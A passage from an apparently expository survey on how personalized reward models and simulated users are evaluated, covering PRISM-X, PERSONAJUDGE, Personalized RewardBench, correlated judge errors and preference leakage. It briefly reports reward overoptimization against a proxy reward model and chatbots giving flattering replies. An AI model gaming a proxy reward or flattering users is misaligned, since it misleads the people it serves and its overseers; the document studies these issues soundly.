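The researchers could have gathered some evidence of the model's accuracy. The interface had a box where participants could keep their favorite movement and a button that played the movement the model predicted they would like best, so the researchers could have reported how often participants preferred the predicted movement to their favorite. They could also have kept a few rankings out of training to test the model's predictions.

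Dennler and colleagues also point out that real preferences may not be a weighted sum of features. For example, someone might enjoy speed up to 2 points and be indifferent to any more. If caution still counts fully, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 3.5 and 2. The weights (1.5, 3) predict the same choices among these three. If the robot then learns a handover with speed 6 and no caution, those weights give it 9 points, ahead of B's 7.5, but its true reward is only 2. A test with a simulated user whose reward is a weighted sum could never reveal this error.

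### Scripted teachers and gold reward models

For longer robot tasks, researchers often use a scripted teacher, a program that reads the simulator's own reward and prefers whichever stretch of behavior earned more. Real people are less consistent, so in 2021 Kimin Lee and colleagues published B-Pref, a benchmark that includes teachers programmed to make errors. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these teachers. The "stochastic" teacher chooses with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, and the "mistaken" teacher reverses a fixed share of its answers.

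Cao and colleagues start from a rough reward, such as one written by hand, and use preferences only to learn a correction to it. They tested this on a simulated arm that has to press a button. An existing method that learns the whole reward from preferences succeeded 16% of the time when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers, and 2% of the time when it reversed 15%. Starting from a hand-written reward raised these figures to 99% and 46%. With the Bradley–Terry teacher, a similar existing method still succeeded 72% of the time, though that test used a different algorithm and less training. A method can therefore look robust to noise when it is robust only to the kind it assumes.

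In 2022, language-model researchers Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model as the teacher, labeling the training data for smaller reward models. As they optimized replies against a smaller reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. Wen and colleagues and Shang and colleagues later also treated reward models' scores as the true reward. A gold model is more complex than a weighted sum, so a learner may be unable to match it exactly, but its scores don't represent any particular person's preferences.

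### Telling people what to prefer

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used real people but assigned their preferences. Its method designs the setting of each question as well as the robot's movements, for instance by rearranging objects on a table, so that the answer reveals more about the person's preferences. In one task, a robot carried coffee across a table, and the researchers told 25 participants to prefer paths that avoided electronics. In the other, a delivery robot was supposed to avoid asphalt roads, and participants learned that crossing grass might use more energy. They answered six questions per task.

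The researchers translated these instructions into weights. For the table, they chose −2 for passing over electronics, −1 for path length, and −0.1 each for fruit and accessories. They then correlated the learned reward with this assigned reward over a grid of possible feature values. Of the two rival methods, RR-DR picks its questions from random movements in random settings, and MBP shows movements based on its current best estimate of the weights.

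| Task | CRED, median correlation | RR-DR | MBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The researchers told participants what to avoid but chose the exact weights themselves. A participant could follow the instructions perfectly and still answer as if path length mattered more or less than those weights imply.

If all the features vary independently and by the same amount over the grid, the correlation equals the cosine between the two sets of weights. A model that penalized only electronics would then score 0.89, and one that penalized only asphalt would score 0.91. By this rough standard, the 0.97 suggests that CRED also learned something about path length, but the 0.78 is lower than the score for following the instruction alone.

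Unlike simulations, studies with assigned preferences test whether people can understand the questions well enough to apply a preference they have been given. In simulation, RR-DR was the only method with random settings that did not fall behind CRED on the street task, but with people it fell well behind. Tung and colleagues explain that RR-DR's paths don't have to reach the goal, which makes them hard for people to interpret. Participants rated the ease of choosing at 4.5 out of 7 for RR-DR and 6 for CRED. So the ranking of two methods can change between simulated and real users, contrary to the usual defense of the inverse crime.

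The study doesn't test whether participants' own preferences are stable or are a weighted sum of these features. People can probably apply a rule such as "avoid electronics" more consistently than they can decide how much delay a safer path is worth, so the correlations may be higher than they would be for people's own preferences. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few very low scores on the table task came from participants who did not follow the instructions, but the learner could equally have failed. Adding a few questions with obvious answers under the instructions would help distinguish these explanations.

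People's preferences don't necessarily follow a reward that an experimenter shows them. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated arm opening a window. Each clip displayed its return, the total reward from the simulator, as a guide for doubtful cases. An error-free scripted teacher would always choose the clip with the higher return. The paper reports that most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return in comparisons like the one it illustrates, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

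Cao and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers disagreed with the simulator's reward. If disagreement is common, a learner that perfectly recovers a scripted teacher's reward has still learned a reward that people don't share. The study then measured how often the trained arm opened the window, which shows that it learned the task but not that it moved in a way the volunteers liked.

### PRISM-X: the human experiment

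Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same experiment with real people and with language models playing those people. They invited back 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each of them talked to four chatbots based on Meta's Llama models:

- The original 8-billion-parameter model.
- A "pooled" model, trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings.
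- A "personal" model, trained on the same ratings but with a short learned code for each participant.
- A "prompted" model, given a written description of the participant instead of further training.

The training method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to adjust the chatbot directly, without fitting a separate reward model. The experiment therefore tests the chatbot trained on a person's preferences, not a reward model's scores.

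Participants did not know which chatbot was which. In each of four conversations, on subjects such as their values or emotional wellbeing, they wrote an opening message, saw all four replies and chose a favorite. They then talked to all four chatbots for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating, relative to the original | Weekly price, relative to the original |
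|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The personal model did better than the original on every measure in the table, but pooled training alone produced three quarters of the gain in ratings. Comparing the personal model only with the original would therefore make the effect of personalization on ratings look four times as large as it was. The personal model's ratings were 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model's, a statistically significant difference. In rankings, the personal model beat the pooled one an estimated 51% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

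Both trained models did better partly because their replies were longer. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the personal model still beat the original, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. This is some evidence that the personal codes captured more than a preference for long answers.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that many preferences are shared, and that a pooled model can already adapt to people through the topics they raise. The small difference may also be due to a lack of data, since PRISM has only about 46 ratings per person. A change of mind over the two years seems a less likely reason, because 92% of participants agreed that their original description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences, although agreeing with one's own earlier statement is easier than making the same choices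 again.

### PRISM-X: the simulated participants

For the simulated version, GPT-4o received each participant's demographic details, a statement of their values and their description of how an AI should behave. In one condition, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them. Kirk and colleagues compared the simulated rankings with the participants' own. There were no true weights to compare with, because a written profile is not a reward function.

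| Source of the predicted ranking | Kendall's tau with the person's ranking | Favorite predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |
| Simulator that read the real conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| Simulator that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| The same ranking for everyone | about 0.18 | about 31% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |

The baseline of 0.57 measures how closely each person's ranking matched the order of their own ratings in the same trial. Kirk and colleagues call it a ceiling, but it isn't a retest. People gave the ratings just after the ranking and could remember it, so they might agree with themselves less after a few days. On the other hand, ranking and rating are different tasks, and tied ratings lower the match. Either way, the simulators scored far below 0.57.

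The figures for a fixed ranking follow from the win rates that Kirk and colleagues estimated from the human rankings. Predicting "personal, pooled, original, prompted" for every participant would match people's full rankings better than the simulator that held its own conversations did, and would name their favorites about as often. The simulator that read the real conversations did slightly better than the fixed ranking on full rankings and clearly better on favorites. The fixed ranking uses the results of the human experiment, which the simulators didn't have, but it uses nothing about the individual. The profiles therefore seem to have been little help to a simulator that hadn't seen the person's real conversations.

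Even so, the overall results were nearly right. The simulator's estimates of the four chatbots' strengths correlated at 0.99 with the human ones when it read the real conversations, and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations. A simulator can get averages right without getting individuals right. Suppose 59% of people prefer the personal model to the original, and a simulator picks the personal model for a random 59% of them. It would reproduce the overall result exactly but agree with individuals only 52% of the time on average.

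The simulators also shared some general preferences with people, such as for long, specific and flattering replies, which pushed the averages in the same direction. Listing the chatbots in random order removed another source of error. When the simulator held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot in its list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for people. If the researchers had always listed the chatbots in the same order, this bias could have decided the result.

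A correlation across only four chatbots can also hide the most important error. The simulator with a correlation of 0.99 ranked the pooled model above the personal one, so its results wrongly indicated that personalization doesn't help. However, the difference between the two models in the human results was so small that another sample of people might also have reversed it.

Simulated users also avoided subjects such as abortion and immigration, varied less from one another than real people did, and kept repeating details from their profiles. On a 10-point scale for natural writing, people averaged 7.3 and simulated users 2.3. The chatbots gave simulated users more flattering and more opinionated replies, so even a perfect judge of those conversations would have been judging different behavior from what the chatbots showed real people. Giving the simulator the person's real opening message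 did not noticeably improve its predictions.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe their way of prompting it as relatively naive. Newer models and methods may well do better. Evidence of that would be predicting individual people's answers much better than a fixed ranking does, since matching the average is too easy a test.

### Imitating a person from their past judgments

A record of someone's decisions may be more informative than a description of the person. *PERSONAJUDGE* tests this with 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 choices between chatbot replies, with "neutral" as a third option. They then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their reasoning aloud. A language model received up to eight of one annotator's past judgments and predicted other judgments by the same person. In some versions, it also received the explanations or a log of mouse activity.

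The recommended version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples and the spoken explanations. It was right 58.1% of the time about which reply was less harmful and 55.8% about which was more helpful, 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points better than the same language model without examples. These results are among the best of 64 versions, all scored on the same test questions, so they are probably somewhat too high. Averaged over all versions, the gains were 2.8 and 1.4 points.

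The study includes a good control for whether the examples teach the model about the individual, which is to use examples from a different annotator instead. Average accuracy was then 2.8 points lower for harmlessness and 4.4 points lower for helpfulness, so the model had learned something specific to the person. But on average it did not significantly beat always predicting the label that person used most often, so much of what it learned may have been only how often the person says "neutral".

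The researchers emphasize the roughly one-fifth of judgments where an annotator disagreed with the majority. A model that follows the majority gets all of these wrong, while *PERSONAJUDGE* got 36–37% right. Random guessing among three labels would get 33%, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask the annotators to repeat any judgments after a delay. Without such a retest, we can't tell whether 58% accuracy is close to the best possible or far below it.

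## Evaluations that share a source with what they evaluate

Many of the tests described so far share data or assumptions with the models they test. A simulated user can follow the learner's own formula, the favorite used to judge a model can come from the rankings it was trained on, and the other pairs in a ranking can reveal the pair held out for testing. Because of this overlap, a test may be unable to detect a certain error at all, or it may detect errors but give a score that is too high.

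### Circular tests and optimistic tests

An evaluation is circular if its standard comes from the same data, assumptions or judge as the model it tests. If the shared source puts the same error into the standard and the model, the test cannot expose that error, however many questions it contains.

For example, an engineer might record only the speed of each handover, fit a reward model to these records, and have an automatic judge score the results from the same records. The model and the judge both rank the four handovers A, B, D, C, so the model gets a perfect score, although the person's true order is D, A, B, C. The test would still catch a model that rewards slow handovers, but it can't show whether the model accounts for caution, because the records leave caution out.

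An evaluation is optimistic if its expected score (the average over many repetitions of the study) is higher than the performance the person would get in use. One lucky result therefore doesn't make an evaluation optimistic. A test with too many easy questions is optimistic but not circular. A worse model would still tend to score lower on it, so the test could have exposed the model's errors.

Circular tests are often optimistic, but they can also be too harsh. A model with the true weights would reproduce the person's order exactly but agree with the speed-only judge on only four of the six pairs (67%).

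Other fields define circularity differently. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* uses "circular analysis", or "double dipping", for any analysis that selects data after looking at them, including by removing outliers, and then tests a claim on the same data. Most of these cases are optimism in the sense used here, because a fresh sample would reveal the problem.

### Why shared errors look like agreement

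Suppose a reward model is wrong about the person's choice on a share a of the questions, a judge is wrong on a share b, and both are wrong on a share c. With two options per question, two wrong answers always match, so

agreement = 1 − a − b + 2c.

A model can therefore agree more with the judge either by making fewer errors or by copying the judge's errors.

Suppose a written profile of a person predicts 70% of their choices. A reward model and a judge both rely on the profile. Each follows it on 90% of the questions, and their departures from it are independent.

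| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Reward model and person | 66% |
| Judge and person | 66% |
| Reward model and judge | 82% |
| Reward model and judge, if their errors were independent | 55% |

A second reward model might predict 80% of the person's choices, with errors unrelated to the profile. The judge would agree with this model only 60% of the time, and so would score it 22 points below the first model, even though the second model predicts the person's choices better.

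Language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Even unrelated models would exceed 33%, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

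Using an evaluator with a different design doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models with Jev, a system that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. Across seven sets of graded judgments, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.60 among the models and 0.39 between the models and the human labels.

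Rao and Callison-Burch caution that noisy human labels or a shared tendency to grade strictly could produce this pattern. Noise probably explains part of it. On four of the six sets with several human raters, the machines agreed with the human label slightly better than one rater agreed with the others.

Adding more judges helps only a little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Checking the judges for contradictions doesn't solve the problem either, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, shared errors that are consistent with one another produce no contradictions.

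The same thing happens with judgments about personalization. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked three people and five language models whether particular facts about a user should affect the reply to a prompt. Agreement beyond chance was 0.60 between two language models, 0.43 between two people, and 0.30 between a language model and a person. The people considered about 20% of the facts relevant and the language models 40–60%. A researcher who saw only the language models' answers would have concluded that the question was fairly easy to settle.

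The study also found that the more often a language model mentioned the user's traits in its own replies, the more it tended to reward such mentions when judging, a habit that could connect a writer with a judge. The rank correlation was 0.90, but across only five models.

### A benchmark built from personal rubrics

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can recognize which of two answers suits a particular user. Its 2,830 questions come from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), which took them from StackExchange, where people post a question with a longer description of what they want to know. For the test questions, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro turned each description into that person's rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. The rubric for "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" includes communication with the supervisor and the effect on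 productivity.

The benchmark then uses the same rubrics at every stage:

1. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, writes the preferred answer with instructions to cover the rubric's points.
2. It writes the rejected answer with instructions to avoid them.
3. Five human annotators score both answers on general quality and on the rubric, and the researchers regenerate unsatisfactory answers.
4. To validate the benchmark, another language model uses the rubrics to grade the replies that different reward models lead to.

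The annotators gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 on the rubrics and the rejected ones about 1.5. These scores confirm that the writer followed its instructions, but not that the people who asked the questions would have made the same choices, because those people never saw the answers. The rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so the paper's claim that the answers differ only in personal fit is too strong.

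The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 72.36%, 75.94% and 75.51% in the benchmark's three subject areas. By default, the reward models were not given the user's earlier posts and had to infer from the question alone what that person wanted an answer to cover. The paper still presents these scores as a failure to capture personal preferences. The researchers attribute the better-than-chance results to rubrics that partly overlap with generally good advice.

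With the rubrics in its prompt, Gemini-3-Flash was right 98–99% of the time, which the paper interprets as the upper limit. This shows that the rubric distinguishes the two answers. But because the answers were written to follow or avoid the rubric, it would distinguish them equally well even if it had nothing to do with what the person prefers.

Suppose the people who asked the questions would choose the benchmark's preferred answer in 80% of pairs. A reward model that scores 76% on the benchmark could then match their choices in anywhere from 56% to 96% of pairs, and the score doesn't show where in that range it falls. The match rate depends on how many of the model's errors are on pairs where these people would reject the benchmark's preferred answer.

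### Does the benchmark predict better replies?

The researchers used six reward models to select the best of 16 replies and to train a small language model with PPO. They ranked the six by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the resulting replies, then compared the two rankings. Their measures include Spearman's rank correlation and NDCG, a score up to 1 that depends mostly on getting the top of the list right. The last column gives the average for a random order of six models.

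| Measure | Best of 16 | PPO | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0 |
| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

These figures are higher than those of two rival benchmarks, whose correlations were 0.03 to 0.14. But a random order of six models would reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The NDCG is high mostly because the same reward model came first on both lists, and any order with the right model on top scores at least 0.90. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both downstream tests.

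The paper cites narrow margins of error, about 3 points for each model's accuracy, to support its rankings. The margins are narrow because each subject area has hundreds of questions, but they don't make up for testing only six reward models.

Even a perfect correlation would have been partly circular, because the rubrics that define the right answers are also used to grade the replies. If a rubric lists five points but the person would rather have a short answer about one of them, every stage has the same error. The automatic judge's preferences matched the annotators' in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the judge and the annotators were applying the same rubrics to answers written to differ on those rubrics.

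The rubrics contain information about individuals. Salemi and Zamani found that one language model's answers scored 0.40 on the rubrics when the model was given the asker's earlier posts, 0.33 with no posts, and 0.28 with someone else's. For GPT-4o-mini, however, the asker's posts raised the score only from 0.468 to 0.471. The benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence that reward models often fail to favor answers covering what a real person asked for, but it doesn't measure how well they predict that person's choices.

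Salemi and Zamani considered letting users pick their favorite answer instead. They objected that a user sees only a few of the possible answers, so the choice may not reflect their true preference. This is a good reason not to treat one choice as a complete standard, but some choices by users would still be valuable because they could contradict the rubric.

When researchers did consult users, automatic judges performed poorly. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict if users liked parts of a personalized research tool's output. The models did no better than always guessing the more common verdict, although the test deliberately included some liked and disliked outputs that were similar in style.

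### Sharing a rubric between training and testing

A shared rubric is more of a problem when a system also trains on it. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) also uses the LaMP-QA questions, and it applies the same point-by-point scoring both to pick the best candidate answers and in its final test. A quirk in how the judge applies the rubric can therefore raise both the training signal and the test score.

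An evaluation can share a source with the system it evaluates even when humans do the rating. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), a 21-item rubric guided the system's development and also served as the raters' form. The researchers acknowledge that hiding which consultations came from the machine doesn't by itself resolve this circularity. Blinding keeps raters from favoring a consultation because a machine produced it, but if the rubric leaves out something patients care about, the raters' form leaves it out too.

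One remedy is to grade the final answers without the training rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses two judges that are given a reference answer instead. One of them comes from a different model family than the training judge. A system can't raise these scores just by exploiting the wording of its training rubric, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that these judges may still share errors with the training judge.

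### When related language models write and grade

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the language model that writes training data is related to the one that later judges the outputs of a model trained on that data. The trained model can pick up the style of the model that wrote the data, and the judge may reward that style for reasons unrelated to quality.

The researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller student model on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other. For a pair of teachers, the preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate with both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher gives its own student 62% of the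 wins and the other teacher gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is (62 − 50)/50 = 24%.

| Relation between writer and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same company, same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score for students of GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so the problem isn't universal. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was only 5.2% when they just labeled which of two answers was better, the setup most like learning a reward model. The experiments used models from 2024, and newer ones may leak more or less.

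Leakage seems to occur mainly through style. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer in 82% of cases. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Leakage was lowest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher for writing. This is a problem for research on preferences, which mostly concerns questions without definite answers.

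Disagreement between two judges can't show which of them is biased. In a separate test with human labels, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favored a related student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favored the student's opponent. Changing the prompt did not help, but a correction fitted on additional held-out examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

*Personalized RewardBench* used Gemini 1.5 Pro to extract the rubrics and Gemini-3-Flash to write the answers. Gemini-3-Flash was also the best at choosing between those answers, which may be because it is unusually good at predicting which points a related model would put in a rubric. Having another company's model extract the rubrics would test this. A preference for its own style can't easily explain the result, since Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in each pair.

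### Optimism without circularity

A researcher can use an independent standard, such as the person's own new answers, and still report a score that is too high.

An evaluation shares a source with the reward model if the model was tuned on the test answers. Suppose a person answers 20 two-choice test questions at random and a researcher tries 32 settings of a reward model on them. If the settings' errors are independent, the best setting gets 73% right on average, although no setting can average better than 50% on new questions.

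Reporting the best of many finished models has the same effect, which shrinks as the test grows. In the earlier example of ten equally accurate models, the best one scored about 10 points too high on 50 answers, but it would score only 1 point too high on 5,000. A circular test would fail to detect the same error at either size. Counting how many versions a researcher tried can be hard. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between looking at data and analyzing them for months, until they lose track of which came first.

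Dropping unclear pairs also raises the score, as it did for the handovers, and a larger test does not fix this. In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had nine annotators choose between answers on behalf of invented users, and excluded pairs with too little agreement. For questions tailored to these users, GPT-4.1 was right on 76.5% of the pairs with high agreement and 69.1% of the 1,682 pairs with moderate agreement, or about 73% overall. If the researchers had also kept the same number of unclear pairs, and GPT-4.1 had been right on 60% of them, its overall accuracy would have been about 69%.

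Excluding pairs that divide the nine annotators makes sense if nobody can say which answer is better. But a real user may find such a pair an easy choice, and a personal reward model should help most on these pairs.

Excluding inconsistent people has a similar effect. If half of a robot's users have an accuracy ceiling of 90% and the other half 60%, a perfect reward model would average 75%. Excluding the less consistent half would raise the same model's average to 90%, which is correct for the people who remain but too high for the robot's users as a whole.

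Excluding people because of their test results is worse. Suppose a model is 70% accurate for everyone and each person answers 20 test questions. Dropping the quarter of people for whom the model scored lowest raises its average measured accuracy to about 74% through chance alone.

Screening annotators can also raise the measured agreement between them. Zhang and colleagues removed two of their seven pilot annotators for answering very differently from the rest, then chose three with moderate to good agreement. The agreement of 0.43 they report between people may therefore be higher than it would be among randomly chosen annotators.

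Finally, researchers sometimes test only the options that a method proposes. The speed-only model's top two handovers are A and B, in the right order, so a test on this pair would miss its misjudgment of D. Although the person's answers are independent of the model, the choice of questions depends on it. If the method never proposes a gentle handover, the test can't detect this error any more than a circular test could.

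The same problem can affect training. Casper and colleagues explain that when a system collects feedback on its own behavior, features that the reward model undervalues gradually disappear from the options people see, so people's answers can't correct the mistake.

### A checklist

The table lists six things that training and evaluation may share. Sharing one doesn't invalidate a study, but the study then can't support a claim that the corresponding error is absent.

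| Do training and evaluation share... | Error that could go unseen | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Items, such as the same options or only those the method proposed? | The model misjudges other kinds of options | Draw test options from everything the person may face |
| Answers, or answers that imply one another? | The model has memorized choices and learned little about the reasons for them | Collect separate answers about new options |
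| Features? | The person cares about something nobody measured | Let the person judge the real options, not descriptions based on the features |
| A choice model, such as Bradley–Terry? | The person chooses differently, so the learned weights are wrong | Test on real answers, or simulate other kinds of mistakes |
| A judge, a rubric or related language models? | The judge's standard differs from the person's | Compare a sample of verdicts with the person's own choices |
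| Exclusions of unclear pairs or inconsistent people? | The model fails on close calls or for the people left out | Report results with and without the exclusions |

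## Asking the person to judge the learned reward and its results

Researchers can avoid many of these shared sources of error by asking the person to judge something new. They can show the person what each reward model would have the machine do, try the reward in a new setting, or describe the inferred preferences in words and ask whether the description is right. The person's judgments are as noisy as their other answers, but no model was fitted to them.

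### A blind choice between two models' picks

A researcher can compare two candidate reward models for the same person by showing the person the option each model scores highest and asking which they prefer, without revealing which model each option came from. Among the handovers A, B, C and D, D scores highest under the true weights and A scores highest under the speed-only weights. The person prefers D to A 73% of the time, so about 35 such choices would give the researcher a good chance of telling which model serves the person better.

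This test uses the person's time well because the two models rank four of the six pairs of handovers the same way, and questions about those four pairs can't show which ranking is better. Its outcome also depends on the difference in regret, which is what matters when the model is used. D also scores highest under the weights (0.7, 1), so their error causes the person no regret among these four handovers.

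A contest between two models can't reveal a mistake that both make if the person sees only the options the models picked, so the researcher should add some options that neither model picked.

In *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016) used people's new choices to decide between two ways of fitting a utility function. In the first part of their experiment, 203 people, mostly undergraduates, each made 22 investment decisions, dividing a budget between an asset that paid out if a coin came up heads and one that paid out if it came up tails. A computer immediately fitted the same utility formula to each person's decisions in two ways. One parameter of the formula measures any extra weight the person gives to the better or the worse outcome, and the other measures how quickly additional money loses its value to them.

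The first method, least squares, makes the predicted investments as close as possible to the actual ones. The second, the money metric, finds the utility function under which the person's decisions would have wasted the least money. Their estimates can differ a lot, because an investment that is far from the predicted one may be almost as good according to the person's own preferences.

In the second part, each person made nine choices between a gamble and a certain payment. The computer had designed these pairs so that the two fits predicted opposite choices. For example, if one fit implied that a gamble was worth 20 tokens to the person and the other implied 24, the certain payment could be 22. When either fit implied a taste for risk, the computer instead set the certain payment to the gamble's average payoff. People did not know that their earlier decisions had shaped these questions.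 One randomly chosen decision determined what they earned.

| Group | Choices predicted by the money-metric fit | People for whom it was right at least 7 times out of 9 | People for whom least squares was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (203) | 54.0% of 1,827 | 61 | 42 |
| Both fits imply a taste for risk (29) | 62.5% of 261 | 15 | 5 |

The 54% comes from questions deliberately chosen to be the hardest for the two fits, and both might be right on most ordinary choices, so it doesn't mean that the better fit is barely better than guessing. The experiment ranks the methods but doesn't measure how good either one is, and it can't test the formula they share. Zrill (2024), in *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction*, used a similar two-part design to test a popular formula of this kind, and found that it predicted choices almost as well as a method that assumes no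 formula.

The 1,827 choices are weaker evidence for the money metric than the same number of independent choices would be, because a person's nine answers tended to go the same way. If each choice were an independent coin flip, one fit would be right at least seven times out of nine for about 36 of the 203 people, but this happened for 103. Counting people is safer. Of those 103 people, the money metric was the better fit for 61 and the other fit was better for 42. A lead at least this large for the money metric would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

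Someone who simply likes certainty would favor whichever fit predicted the certain payment more often. This bias seems small, because the money-metric fit predicted that payment in 50.7% of the pairs.

The result for people with a taste for risk shows another advantage of returning with new questions. Someone who enjoys risk will never choose some mixed investments from a budget line, because a more extreme one is always available. The first part therefore revealed little about how such people rank those mixed investments, however many decisions they made. Questions in the second part could cover those investments directly.

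### An option chosen by another person's model

Halevy and colleagues compared two models of the same person. Researchers who want to show that a model has learned an individual's preferences need a different comparison, because some options please almost everyone.

Suppose a model fitted to one user picks a movement worth 5 to that user, and a typical movement is worth 2. The user will prefer the model's pick 95% of the time. But suppose a model fitted to somebody else picks a movement worth 4 to this user. The user will still prefer that pick to the typical movement 88% of the time, so most of the first model's apparent success comes from avoiding clumsy movements, which nobody likes. If the user compares the two models' picks directly, they will prefer their own model's pick 73% of the time, and only the lead over 50% is evidence that the model learned preferences particular to them.

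The control works best when two people judge the results of each other's models as well as their own. Suppose Dana and Eli each choose blind between the pick of Dana's model and the pick of Eli's model. If they want exactly the same things and Dana's model happened to find a better movement, Dana might choose the pick of Dana's model 73% of the time, while Eli chooses the pick of Eli's model 27% of the time. On average, they choose their own model's pick 50% of the time, as they should when their preferences don't differ, however much better one pick is in general.

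If instead Dana belongs to the speed group from the earlier example, with weights of (1.5, 0.5), and Eli to the caution group, with weights of (0.5, 1.5), accurate models will pick A for Dana and D for Eli. On average, Dana and Eli will choose their own model's pick 96% of the time.

For a fair comparison, both models need the same method and the same amount of data. The researcher should match people at random, since choosing partners with opposite tastes would exaggerate the benefit of personalization. Cases where both models pick the same option should count as ties, with each tie worth half a win. If the picks coincide in 60% of the contests and people's own models win 80% of the rest, the overall win rate is 62%, which is a fairer measure of the benefit of personalization than 80%.

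*PRISM-X* used a pooled model as the control in its blind comparisons, rather than another person's model. A pooled model is usually harder to beat because it is built to suit as many people as possible, so beating it shows that personalization is worthwhile. A win over another person's model shows that what the model learned is specific to its user, but a pooled model might still have served that user as well.

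### Gaits and food donations

Some researchers have no plausible substitute for the person's verdict. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tuned the walk of a motorized exoskeleton that moves its wearer's legs. They also measured the wearers' energy use, but it did not indicate which gaits people preferred, because the wearer doesn't need to make any effort.

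Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimeters. After each trial they compared the gait with the previous one, and could ask for longer or shorter steps. The researchers then took the step lengths that each person's fitted model scored highest and lowest, and one in between. Each person walked with all three in random order and ranked them without knowing the model's scores. All three people's rankings matched their models' rankings. Random rankings would all match only once in 216 attempts, so the models had almost certainly learned something.

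It is less clear that the models had learned anything specific to each person. The study reports that the preferred step lengths were similar, though not identical, so a model fitted to one participant might have predicted the other two rankings as well. Telling the best of 15 step lengths from the worst is also an easy test. And because the method tries promising gaits more often, people had probably walked more with steps close to the best one, and may have liked them partly because they were familiar. Researchers still tune exoskeletons to people's preferences, as in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), and they could test whether a model is specific to its wearer by adding one gait from another wearer's model to the final ranking, which would require only one more short walk.

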